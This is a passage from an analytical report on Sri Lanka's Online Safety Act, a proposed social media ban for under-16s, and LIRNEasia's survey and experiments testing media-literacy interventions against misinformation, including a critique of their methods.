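| 20 | Harassing someone by publishing private information | 5 years, doubled for repeat offenders | 500,000, doubled for repeat offenders |
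| 21 | Publishing abusive or pornographic images of a child | 20 years | 1,000,000 |

The offences about communal tension all require a false statement, so they do not cover hate speech that makes no factual claim, such as a post calling for attacks on Muslims. Prosecutors would have to use the older laws against such speech.

*Implications of “Online Safety” Bill* (Samarajiva, 2023) describes two ways to get an order against a post under the draft law, which Parliament kept as sections 23 and 24 of the Act. Under the draft, the first began with a complaint to the Commission, which could be as informal as a phone call. If the Commission investigated and found enough material, it could give the person responsible 24 hours to stop the statement circulating. If that person failed to comply, the Commission could give the internet provider or platform another 24 hours to block or remove the statement.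 Ignoring the Commission's directive could bring up to five years in prison or a fine of up to one million rupees.

Samarajiva objected that a court would be involved only at the end of this process, to decide whether someone had disobeyed, not whether the Commission had been right about the statement.

The second route was to go straight to a magistrate, who could issue a conditional order against the person or the platform. The order became final if the person did not appear within seven days. Otherwise, the magistrate had to finish the hearing within two weeks.

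### From bill to Act

The Minister of Public Security presented the bill on 3 October 2023, according to the Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Online Safety Bill* (2023). LIRNEasia's *Online Safety* records that 45 petitioners challenged it in the Supreme Court, and that even the committee formed in 2021 to advise on the law appeared to have distanced itself from the text.

In November the Court ruled that Parliament could pass the bill by a simple majority if it amended 31 provisions, according to LIRNEasia's *social media Archives*. The bill let the President choose the commissioners alone, while the Act requires the Constitutional Council's approval. But the Act also broadened the harassment offence, which covered only a "statement of fact" in the bill and covers any statement under section 20 of the Act.

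Parliament passed the Act on 24 January 2024 by 108 votes to 62. According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Global Lessons for Rethinking Sri Lanka’s Online Safety Act* (2025), the Human Rights Commission of Sri Lanka objected the next month that the final text did not fully make the changes the Court had required. Within weeks, the cabinet approved amendments from a four-member expert team. Wijedasa described these amendments as expansive in *Amendments to Online Safety Act in progress, experts weigh in*.

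### The case for the Act

The government's stated aim was to protect people from harm caused by prohibited statements online. It had evidence of a real problem, since Facebook had for years been slow to act on complaints and the older laws gave victims no quick way to get a post removed. After the Easter bombings, Hasangani (2020) had argued in *Tech Giants TechPlomacy and Mitigating Online Radicalization* that companies should govern their own platforms but states also had to play an active part.

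The government also promoted the Act as protection for women whose partners harassed them with intimate images. Section 20 includes a closely matching example, in which someone posts a former partner's photographs and phone number, and strangers start calling to ask for sex. Many organisations, including the Human Rights Commission, praised the bill for covering online child abuse, according to Global Voices' *The UK and Sri Lanka* (2023).

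*What to do about Online Safety Act?* (Samarajiva and Ranasinghe, 2025) acknowledges that ordinary people feel helpless when something bad happens to them online, don't know whom to complain to and want the material removed as soon as possible. The two LIRNEasia researchers say they first read section 20 as protecting women, but they question whether the Act delivers that protection.

### Would it work fast enough?

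Samarajiva's first objection was that a poorly funded "Online Truth Commission" would act too slowly to stop the spread of a video like the livestream of the 2019 Christchurch mosque attacks, and would issue its orders after the damage was done.

The draft's deadlines support his argument. The two notices could take 48 hours, in addition to the time the Commission needed to investigate. In 2018, mobs burned homes within two days of Weerasinghe's video from Digana.

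The government had not set up the Commission by October 2025, so its speed was untested. Samarajiva and Ranasinghe counted six cases under the magistrates' route by that date, of which one had been dismissed on preliminary objections and five were unfinished. They concluded that "the Act is a failure" as a means of prompt takedown.

That claim is too strong, because a court can issue an order before a case is finished. Ranasinghe herself later described three cases in which magistrates had restrained people from publishing. Such an order may help someone whose reputation is at stake, but it does much less against a rumour, because strangers can copy it faster than a complainant can name them.

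Samarajiva and Ranasinghe would replace the Commission with a small unit inside the telecommunications regulator or SL-CERT, the national computer emergency team. The unit would screen complaints and pass them to platforms through a fast channel, and people could appeal arbitrary takedowns to a court or review body. They expect orders from a Commission would only make platforms consult their lawyers and respond more slowly.

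This would be simpler and less threatening than the Act, but it would depend on the companies' goodwill. LIRNEasia thinks Facebook's direct line to the government after the 2018 block achieved little. A faster channel might shorten the delays at YouTube, but it would not make companies remove posts they believe their rules allow.

### Punishment, prevention and vague offences

Samarajiva also argued that the bill focused on punishment instead of prevention and deterrence. The long prison terms support this criticism, but it does not account for the Commission's non-punitive powers, which include a right of reply, a corrections website and codes of practice for platforms. The codes could in principle prevent harm.

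He also suggested, less charitably, that the imprecise drafting may have been deliberate ("not a bug, it's a feature"). If nobody knows what the law prohibits, users and platforms will censor themselves. On this reading, the Act does prevent harm by reducing harmful posts, but it also reduces legitimate criticism, which a democracy shouldn't accept.

The drafting is loose enough that Section 20 counts as harassment anything that distresses a person or creates an "offensive environment" for them. Samarajiva compared it with laws in California and the United Kingdom, which apply only to intimate images. The Sri Lankan wording might cover a journalist who published a minister's private messages, if a court thought the journalist meant to harass the minister.

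Self-censorship is hard to measure because it leaves no record, but there is evidence that the Act has been used in ways that would encourage it. In a submission to the committee reviewing the Act, the International Commission of Jurists (ICJ, 2025), a human rights organisation of judges and lawyers, reported that public authorities and members of parliament had invoked the Act to accuse people of spreading false information or making derogatory statements.

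LIRNEasia's experts differ on how much of the Act to keep. In LIRNEasia's *Suggested Amendments to the Online Safety Act No 09 of 2024* (2025), the legal consultant Ashwini Natesan proposed keeping section 12 with a precise definition of "false statement". She would narrow section 20 to the non-consensual sharing of intimate or private images and communications, extend the child abuse section to deepfakes, and repeal offences that duplicate other laws. Samarajiva and Ranasinghe would delete section 12 and abolish the Commission, arguing that five people outside the judiciary should not decide what is true.

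Natesan proposed keeping the Commission but having the President appoint its members on the Constitutional Council's recommendation. She worried that the present wording could reduce the Council's approval to a formality. The Act offers more protection than this suggests, because the President has to nominate someone else if the Council rejects a nominee, and approved members take office automatically if the President fails to appoint them within 14 days. But the Council can't put forward its own candidates.

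### Defamation and who has used the Act

Ranasinghe mainly objects that the Act moves private disputes into the criminal justice system. In *Is the Online Safety Act an unnecessary piece of law?* (Daily FT, 2025), she argued that civil courts could already deal with online defamation through injunctions, damages and apologies.

Her evidence is two lawsuits by Ali Sabry, a former justice minister. In May 2021 he sued a monk over remarks on YouTube and Facebook, seeking 1.5 billion rupees. The court granted interim relief, and the two settled in early 2022 after the monk agreed not to repeat the allegations. Sabry also sued a local politician who had accused him of improperly influencing a judge. That case ended with a published apology and a donation of one million rupees to a cancer hospital.

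These cases show that civil law can work for a senior lawyer with the means to sue, though the second case took about four years. Ranasinghe recommends faster injunctions and simpler procedures, which implies that the existing remedy is slow. Civil defamation law is also little use to someone whose former partner posts genuine photographs, since nothing false has been said, or to a whole community accused by rumour of poisoning food.

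Her argument is much stronger for the disputes that people have brought under the Act. The three orders she described protected the army commander, Hiru Media Network and Janaka Ratnayake, a former head of the public utilities regulator. All three could plausibly have gone to civil court. The orders resemble civil injunctions, and she named no one whom a court had convicted, although the orders came from magistrates' courts, which mainly handle crime.

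Samarajiva and Ranasinghe counted six cases. None of the complainants was a woman, and all but one were involved in politics. The two suspect that the Act's framers wanted to give politicians a substitute for criminal defamation, which is no longer an offence in Sri Lanka. The cases can't prove what the framers intended. Women may have stayed away because a court case would draw more attention to the images, or because the Commission, which would have been easier to approach, did not exist. Still, after more than a year and a half, the Act had led to no known case of the kind the government used to justify it.

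### Sri Lanka, India and Bangladesh

LIRNEasia has also compared social media regulation in Sri Lanka, India and Bangladesh. It worked with the rule of law programme of Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German political foundation, and with researchers at the National Law University Delhi and BRAC University. The joint report, *Social Media Regulation and the Rule of Law*, found that power over social media was concentrated in the executive in all three countries. Courts and parliaments had no effective oversight of orders to block content, suspend the internet or hand over users' data. Governments often cited state security to justify the resulting secrecy.

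A ministry ordered Sri Lanka's social media blocks, which fits this finding. The Online Safety Act fits less well because, although its Commission would issue notices without a judge, the route people have used so far begins with a magistrate.

The report also covers safe harbour, the rule that a platform isn't liable for what its users post. India and Bangladesh both grant this exemption conditionally, and the researchers saw signs that recent laws were weakening it. Jayasinha and de Mel explain that in India, for example, a platform has to warn users against prohibited content and appoint an officer to handle complaints.

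A company facing heavy penalties has good reason to remove anything that might be illegal. Critics made this point about Germany's 2017 law, which gave platforms 24 hours to remove "manifestly" unlawful posts. Small countries also face the opposite risk, that platforms won't comply. Facebook representatives defied summonses from authorities in Britain and Canada, so the company may find it easy to ignore a notice from Sri Lanka.

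### Verité's alternative: reputational cost

Jayasinha and de Mel concluded that platforms moderate badly when left alone and that governments abuse the power to make them moderate better. They proposed that civil society groups also put pressure on platforms by organising public criticism and boycotts, which would make poor moderation expensive because platforms need users and advertisers.

Their main example is Stop Hate for Profit, a July 2020 campaign in which at least 1,200 companies stopped advertising on Facebook. Facebook promptly reassessed its moderation policies. In April 2021, English football clubs and players boycotted social media for four days over racist abuse, and Facebook and Twitter both pledged to improve.

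In these examples, large advertisers and famous clubs in rich countries won mostly promises. Sri Lankan users have far less commercial weight. Hate speech against a minority may also be popular with the majority, in which case local users won't boycott anyone over it. Jayasinha and de Mel recognise that polarisation can produce more hateful content than other users can report.

Facebook's response to the 2018 block nevertheless gives Verité's approach some support, since embarrassment seems to have made the company act after years of complaints had failed. The approach also gives the state no new power to misuse, unlike the Act and LIRNEasia's takedown unit. But companies can drop promises made under bad publicity once the publicity fades, as Meta's loosening of its moderation rules in 2025 suggests.

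### Keeping under-16s off social media

On 24 June 2026 Faiszer Musthapha, an opposition member of parliament, submitted a private member's bill to keep children under 16 off social media. According to Daily FT's *Private Bill seeks social media ban for children under 16* (2026), the minister for child affairs could require internet providers and platforms to block under-16s, limit how long minors use certain services each day and set the hours when they may do so. A commissioner under the National Child Protection Authority would investigate complaints and carry out inspections.

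Ranasinghe analysed the bill in *Protecting children online* (Daily FT, 2026). She agreed that children need stronger protection but found that the bill copied only part of Australia's law, the first of its kind. Both the bill and the Australian law define social media broadly enough to cover many services not normally considered social media. Australia's minister could exempt services, and did so for messaging apps such as WhatsApp, but the Sri Lankan bill left out this power.

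A careful minister might get a similar result by applying the regulations only to certain platforms. But the bill would leave that choice to the minister, and applying them more broadly could cut teenagers off from family chats. Teenagers can also get around blocking by installing VPNs, as easily as adults did in 2018.

LIRNEasia's *Protecting Children Online* (2026) reports that Ranasinghe called for research, public consultation and a study of local risks before any ban. LIRNEasia has been studying digital literacy training for adolescents, which does not require a ban.

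### Where the laws stand in December 2026

The Online Safety Act still appears to be law, although President Anura Kumara Dissanayake's party came to power in 2024 promising to remove its restrictions on free expression. The previous government had published amendments to the Act on 31 July 2024, but there is no sign that Parliament has passed them. In August 2025 a committee invited public comments on both the Act and the amendments. Samarajiva (2025) responded in *LIRNEasia’s Comments on the Online Safety Act and Amendments* that the framers had failed to understand how content goes viral.

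Ravi Karunanayake, a member of parliament, introduced a separate bill to repeal the whole Act in May 2025. Party leaders scheduled a debate on it for 23 June 2026, according to Daily Mirror's *Online Safety Bill to be repealed this month*. On 26 June, Lanka Newspapers' *President Dissanayake Confirms Online Safety Act to Be Scrapped and Replaced* (2026) reported that the president would not implement the Act and planned to replace it with a new law. The report gave no timetable and did not quote him directly. Even without the Commission, people could still go to magistrates under section 24, the part of the Act that politicians have used, until Parliament repeals it.

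The under-16 bill has not become law either, and the government has been working on its own plans. News 1st's *Sri Lanka Plans to Ban Social Media for Kids* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the minister for women and child affairs promised to ban social media for children under 12. According to Lanka Newspapers' *Sri Lanka Moves to Shield Children from Social Media Dangers* (2026), by late October the government was preparing a law expected to cover online grooming, harmful content and platform accountability, but had not announced the details.

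## Training and fact-checking for users

Training and fact-checking aim to change what people do when they encounter a rumour, whereas blocking, automated moderation and criminal law act on content or the people who publish it. Trainers teach media literacy, which means judging where information comes from and whether to believe it. Fact-checkers investigate individual claims and publish what they find.

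In Sri Lanka, this approach has the advantage that it gives the government no new power to misuse and doesn't need Facebook's cooperation. It can also help against rumours in private WhatsApp groups, which moderators mostly cannot read, and against false stories on television. Trainers also tend to work closely with affected communities and can adapt quickly to new kinds of deception, according to a chapter by LIRNEasia's Samaratunga and Galpaya in Ncube, Wasserman and Seward's *Information Disorder and Resilience in the Global South* (2026).

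Critics say training and fact-checking shift responsibility onto individuals, who then get the blame for what they read. According to MediaWell's *The Global Majority Has Its Own Counter Disinformation Agenda*, big technology companies often prefer these measures. Google and Meta have both supported literacy programmes by Sarvodaya Fusion, a Sri Lankan community organisation that also ran the training in LIRNEasia's studies.

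### What people said in the 2024 survey

In August and September 2024 LIRNEasia ran a national survey on who believes false news. Interviewers worked in 150 Grama Niladhari divisions, Sri Lanka's smallest administrative units, and aimed to question one randomly chosen adult in each of 20 households per division. The interviewers had to finish before the presidential election of 21 September, according to the survey's methodology note, LIRNEasia's *Human Factors in the Information Disorder and Finding Measures to Counter* (2025). LIRNEasia replaced six divisions after objections from religious leaders, residents and officials, and police briefly detained some interviewers.

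Participants first had to read a short passage aloud, so the results describe only adults who can read. To read the test items, 1,797 people chose Sinhala, 813 chose Tamil and 10 chose English. LIRNEasia left the English readers out of the analysis, which is why its documents give totals of both 2,610 and 2,620. The Tamil readers are not the same as the Tamil community, since most Muslims in Sri Lanka also speak Tamil.

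LIRNEasia's *Do Most People Share Misinformation Knowingly?* (2025) compares the two groups' answers:

| Answer | Asked of | Sinhala | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share news with others | Everyone | 81% | 74% |
| Usually check it first | People who share news | 66% | 64% |
| Know they have received false news | Everyone | 66% | 57% |
| Found out by asking family or friends | People who know they received it | 47% | 48% |
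| Found out from newspapers, radio or TV | People who know they received it | 46% | 40% |
| Found out from a fact-checking site | People who know they received it | Under 7% | About 2% |
| Have knowingly shared false news | People who share news and know they have received false news | 56% | 54% |

The post gives the share of Tamil sharers who check first as 74%. The table uses 64%, from the slides in LIRNEasia's *Dissecting the Information Disorder*, because the other answers to that question add up to 36%. The 74% seems to be a repeat of the figure for people who share news.

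These are people's own accounts of their habits, and few will admit to an interviewer that they pass on news without checking it. The methods they described are also weak, since relatives may have seen the same rumour in the same family chat. Television and newspapers are not always reliable either. Verité Research's *Information Disorder and Mainstream Media in Sri Lanka* found that the mainstream media can produce false content as well as distribute it.

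Most people do not knowingly share misinformation. The 54% figure covers only Tamil readers who share news and know they have received false news. The 207 who admitted knowingly sharing misinformation were about a quarter of all Tamil respondents. Among those who admitted it, 61% said they wanted to tell others that the story was wrong, and only 3% said they liked to fool people. Among Sinhala readers who had done the same, 46% wanted to correct the story, but 41% thought it carried a positive message.

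When LIRNEasia asked Tamil readers which sources they trusted, 58% named Sri Lankan television, 26% Facebook and 19% word of mouth from friends and relatives in the country. Yet 38% said they considered whether family or friends had shared a story when deciding whether to believe it. This partly supports Samarajiva's argument about affinity circles, because more readers relied on friends and family to judge a particular story than named them as a trusted source.

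### What the card test measured

In addition to collecting people's own accounts, LIRNEasia had interviewers show each person 40 cards with short news items and ask whether each item was true, mostly true, mostly false or false. The fact-checking group Watchdog wrote the cards, basing them on stories already circulating in Sri Lanka. Sixteen cards covered the economy, 12 the climate and 12 ethnic or religious affairs. Each of the four ratings was correct for ten cards. The Sinhala and Tamil cards differed, so the two groups' scores are not directly comparable.

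An exact answer earned three points, and other answers earned one point less for each step away from it on the four-step scale. Someone shown a false card, for example, earned two points for "mostly false", one for "mostly true" and none for "true".

These points come from the slides. In the methodology note, calling a mostly false card "false" earns one point instead of two. The slides are probably right, because calling a mostly true card "true" earns two.

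Total scores can run from 20 to 120. LIRNEasia published no benchmark for guessing, but it is easy to work out from the points. Someone answering at random would average 1.5 points on each true or false card and 2 points on each of the others, for a total of 70. Other ways of answering give these totals:

| Way of answering | Slides | Methodology note |
|---|---|---|
| At random (average) | 70 | 67.5 |
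| "True" to every card | 60 | 60 |
| "False" to every card | 60 | 50 |
| "Mostly true" to every card | 80 | 80 |
| "True" to all true and mostly true cards, "false" to the rest | 100 | 90 |

Tamil readers scored between 51 and 99. LIRNEasia used a clustering method to group similar scores, dividing the readers into low scorers (below 73), middle scorers (73 to 81) and high scorers (above 81). It estimated that the low and high groups each represented about 700,000 people, and the middle group about 1.04 million.

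Someone who answered "mostly true" to all 40 cards without reading them would therefore finish near the top of the middle group. People who guessed between "mostly true" and "mostly false" would also average 80, and about a third of them would reach the high group by luck. The score reflects both the ability to judge news and a preference for cautious answers.

The combined score can show that one group did better than another on average. It can't show how many Tamil readers can recognise misinformation, because the bands describe positions within the sample, not a standard of competence. It also doesn't distinguish people who believed false stories from people who doubted true ones. Publishing separate scores for the true and false cards would make that distinction.

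### Who scored high and who scored low

Among Tamil readers, high scorers tended to be under 38, have higher education and come from wealthier households. Low scorers tended to be 47 or older, with primary schooling or none. High scorers were also more likely to use social media, which does not fit the idea that social media makes people gullible. They more often compared several sources before sharing a story, while low scorers relied on family and friends.

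High scorers had better digital literacy, which LIRNEasia measured by asking whether people had recently used an internet-connected device to find, evaluate, store or share information. They also did better on four trick questions that test analytical thinking, such as what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place. The right answer is second, though the quick answer is first. Two-thirds of Tamil readers got at most one of the four right.

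These traits overlap, since young people are more likely to be online and wealthier people are more likely to have gone to university, so the comparison doesn't show that teaching an older person to use a smartphone would raise their score. Some of the gap may also come from answering style, if educated people choose the "mostly" answers more often.

LIRNEasia found that high and low scorers did not differ in polarisation or open-mindedness. It measured polarisation by asking how far people trusted other ethnic and religious groups and how comfortable they would be with, for example, a neighbour, doctor or in-law from one of them. A difference might have been expected in a country where rumours about Muslims have led to riots, but the test was poorly suited to detecting one. Only 12 of the 40 cards covered ethnic or religious affairs, and a prejudiced person may judge economic news well and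 still believe stories about sterilisation pills. On open-mindedness, 85% of Tamil readers scored at the middle of the scale, leaving little variation to compare.

### The five interventions

LIRNEasia then tested whether it could improve people's scores. Between December 2024 and January 2025, it recruited 1,529 people aged 18 to 65. Of these, 802 read the cards in Sinhala and 727 in Tamil. LIRNEasia chose participants to fill quotas for traits such as age, education and income, so the sample is not nationally representative. The experiment's methodology note, also titled *Human Factors in the Information Disorder and Finding Measures to Counter* (2025), lists participants from eight districts, two in each of four provinces, so the slides' figure of seven must be a mistake.

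Participants came to a test centre, classified 40 cards, and went to one of six groups:

| Group | Activity | People |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A 45-minute class by Sarvodaya Fusion | 236 |
| Video | A 10-minute film by Verité Research | 258 |
| Game | A story game by the Marga Institute, about 15 minutes long | 265 |
| WhatsApp | 20 minutes reading fact-checks in a Sri Lanka Press Institute group, then two weeks as a member | 265 |
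| Website | 20 minutes on the fact-checking site Fact Crescendo | 257 |
| Control | 20 minutes reading newspaper articles | 248 |

They classified 40 new cards straight afterwards and another 40 at home at least two weeks later.

All five interventions brought modest overall improvements among Sinhala readers, while the control group's scores got worse. Training and the video did best, according to Daily FT's *66% of Sinhala news consumers encounter false or misleading information* (2025). Training worked particularly well for rural people and those aged 46 to 65, while the video helped women more than men.

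Among Tamil readers, all five interventions raised scores, and the game raised them most. The website helped most with economic news. On ethnic and religious news, the topic closest to the 2018 rumours, LIRNEasia reported that all five helped in the short term. Its chart of overall gains goes up to only four points, on a test with a 100-point range.

### Did the interventions cause the gains?

LIRNEasia calculated improvement by comparing each group's later scores with its own baseline, which does not separate the effect of a lesson from anything else that changed between the rounds. Subtracting the control group's change from the change in each of the other groups would make this possible. LIRNEasia charted the control group's results but did not report these differences. For Sinhala readers, the subtraction would probably make the interventions look better, because the control group's scores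 declined.

The three sets of cards may not have been equally hard. They covered similar topics in the same proportions, but LIRNEasia does not report testing their difficulty. *Climate Misinformation* (2025) shows that Sinhala readers' climate scores fell after every intervention, both immediately and two weeks later. LIRNEasia suggested that climate misinformation may be harder to detect and that current interventions could do harm. But if the topic were just harder, scores would have been low in every round instead of falling. Harder climate cards in the later rounds are a simpler explanation than five interventions all making people worse at the task.

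Harder cards could also explain the decline in the Sinhala control group, since adults are unlikely to lose much of their ability to judge news in two weeks. Galpaya argued that "not doing anything is not an option" because people without any intervention kept getting worse. Tiredness may have lowered the second score, because participants classified 80 cards in one visit, but the third round took place on another day. LIRNEasia could have controlled for differences in difficulty between the card sets by giving them to different people in different orders.

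Subtracting the control group's change would remove the effect of card difficulty, since all the groups saw the same cards in their own language. However, staff told the five treated groups about the information disorder and said that the activity would help them identify false information, but did not tell the control group. Any advantage over the control group may therefore come from the warning instead of the lesson.

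A warning could raise scores without improving judgement, because it may push people towards cautious answers. Someone guessing at random would gain about four points on average by guessing only between "mostly true" and "mostly false" on 16 of the 40 cards. That is as large as the biggest gain LIRNEasia's Tamil chart could show. A control group that received the same warning would have separated the effect of caution from any improvement in judgement.

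The ranking of the interventions is even less certain. Each intervention had only about 110 to 140 participants per language. LIRNEasia compared five interventions on four measures (the overall score and the three topics) at two points in time, which makes 40 tests per language. If no intervention had any effect, about two of these tests would still pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. LIRNEasia then split the results by age, sex, education, income and location, which adds many more chances for error. It also ran the training on separate occasions from the other activities, so training participants may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the training.

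The Sinhala results still suggest that some combination of lesson and warning helped, since the treated groups' overall scores rose while the control group's fell. The finding that training suits Sinhala readers and a game suits Tamil readers needs another trial before anyone spends much money acting on it.

The results for the website are also weak evidence of its effect in ordinary life. LIRNEasia handed people a tablet with the site already open, but hardly anyone in the survey had used such sites to identify false news. WhatsApp is a more realistic way to deliver fact-checks, since 88% of Tamil social media users already use it.

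Three to four months later, LIRNEasia interviewed 31 participants. Many said they had become more cautious, and they asked for practical examples, reminders and more frequent follow-up. Trust in social media had declined in all the treated groups. This decline may be sensible, but people who distrust everything will also ignore true warnings.

Studies elsewhere have also had mixed results. Ncube and colleagues summarise a 2025 review by Anstead, Edwards, Livingstone and Stoilova. In one study from that review, students became worse at spotting automated accounts after training. In another, a media literacy course did not significantly improve the quality of the sources students chose for research.

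### Proposals from the November 2025 workshop

On 11 November 2025 LIRNEasia brought researchers, journalists, teachers and civil society groups together in Colombo to design responses based on its findings. According to LIRNEasia's *From Evidence to Action* (2025), they came up with four proposals:

- An AI tool that detects misinformation and links users to media literacy material.
- A local early warning system, in which village officers, religious leaders, teachers and police officers learn to spot harmful rumours and respond before they escalate.
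- A study of how people in different regions use each platform, followed by training tailored to those platforms.
- A network of local ambassadors who check facts, report emerging rumours and pass information to national media.

The early warning system makes the most direct use of the survey's findings, because low scorers trusted information from local leaders and relatives more than high scorers did. It could also work faster than a website that few people visit. But it depends on local leaders not believing the rumours themselves. A police officer or monk who shares his community's suspicion of Muslims could give a false story more authority. Participants listed the risk of reinforcing existing biases among the main obstacles, along with funding and political sensitivities.

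The experiment did not test any of these proposals. LIRNEasia has said that, with enough money, it would like to test combinations of measures, including some that only platforms can carry out, such as labelling or demoting posts.

### Children and adolescents

Workshop participants wanted continuous engagement instead of one-off awareness campaigns. LIRNEasia's research on children supports this because it followed them for a year instead of two weeks. LIRNEasia's *information disorder Archives* describes a two-year project on digital literacy among people aged 11 to 18. Ncube and colleagues report results for 90 children aged 11 to 14 from Colombo, the poorer rural district of Monaragala and the tea-growing district of Nuwara Eliya.

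Sarvodaya Fusion gave 59 of the children a one-hour class on personal information, fake content and passwords, based on Google's "Be Internet Awesome" curriculum. The other 31 received no training. Researchers interviewed the trained children after six months and both groups after a year. They also spoke to 91 parents or guardians.

Before the class, many children forwarded chain messages without much thought. One boy had shared a message saying it would make snow fall. Six months after the class, children said they had ignored offers of free data and threats that someone would die if they didn't forward a post. Several had taught friends or relatives what they had learned.

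A year after the class, the children still remembered how to make a strong password. Most could no longer describe harder techniques, such as reverse image search to find where a picture first appeared. They had gone back to relying on instinct and visual clues. One boy remembered learning to check whether a video was fake, but not how. Samaratunga and Galpaya concluded that the class had made children more resilient for up to six months, but that the effect had worn off by twelve.

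This evidence comes mainly from what children told interviewers, so it can't show how much better they became at judging real posts. The researchers also counted some doubtful methods as skills. Some children said they took large numbers of likes and comments as a sign that something was authentic, but popular rumours get those too. Others looked for odd colours or lines as signs that a video had been edited, but AI-generated videos may not have them.

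Children also received false content from people they trusted. One boy opened a scam link that his father had sent and forwarded it before realising what it was. Samaratunga and Galpaya therefore recommended lessons for parents and role-play exercises about messages from trusted people. They also recommended refresher sessions two to four times a year and including media literacy in the school curriculum. The children said their computing lessons rarely covered misinformation and mostly involved identifying computer parts and memorising definitions.
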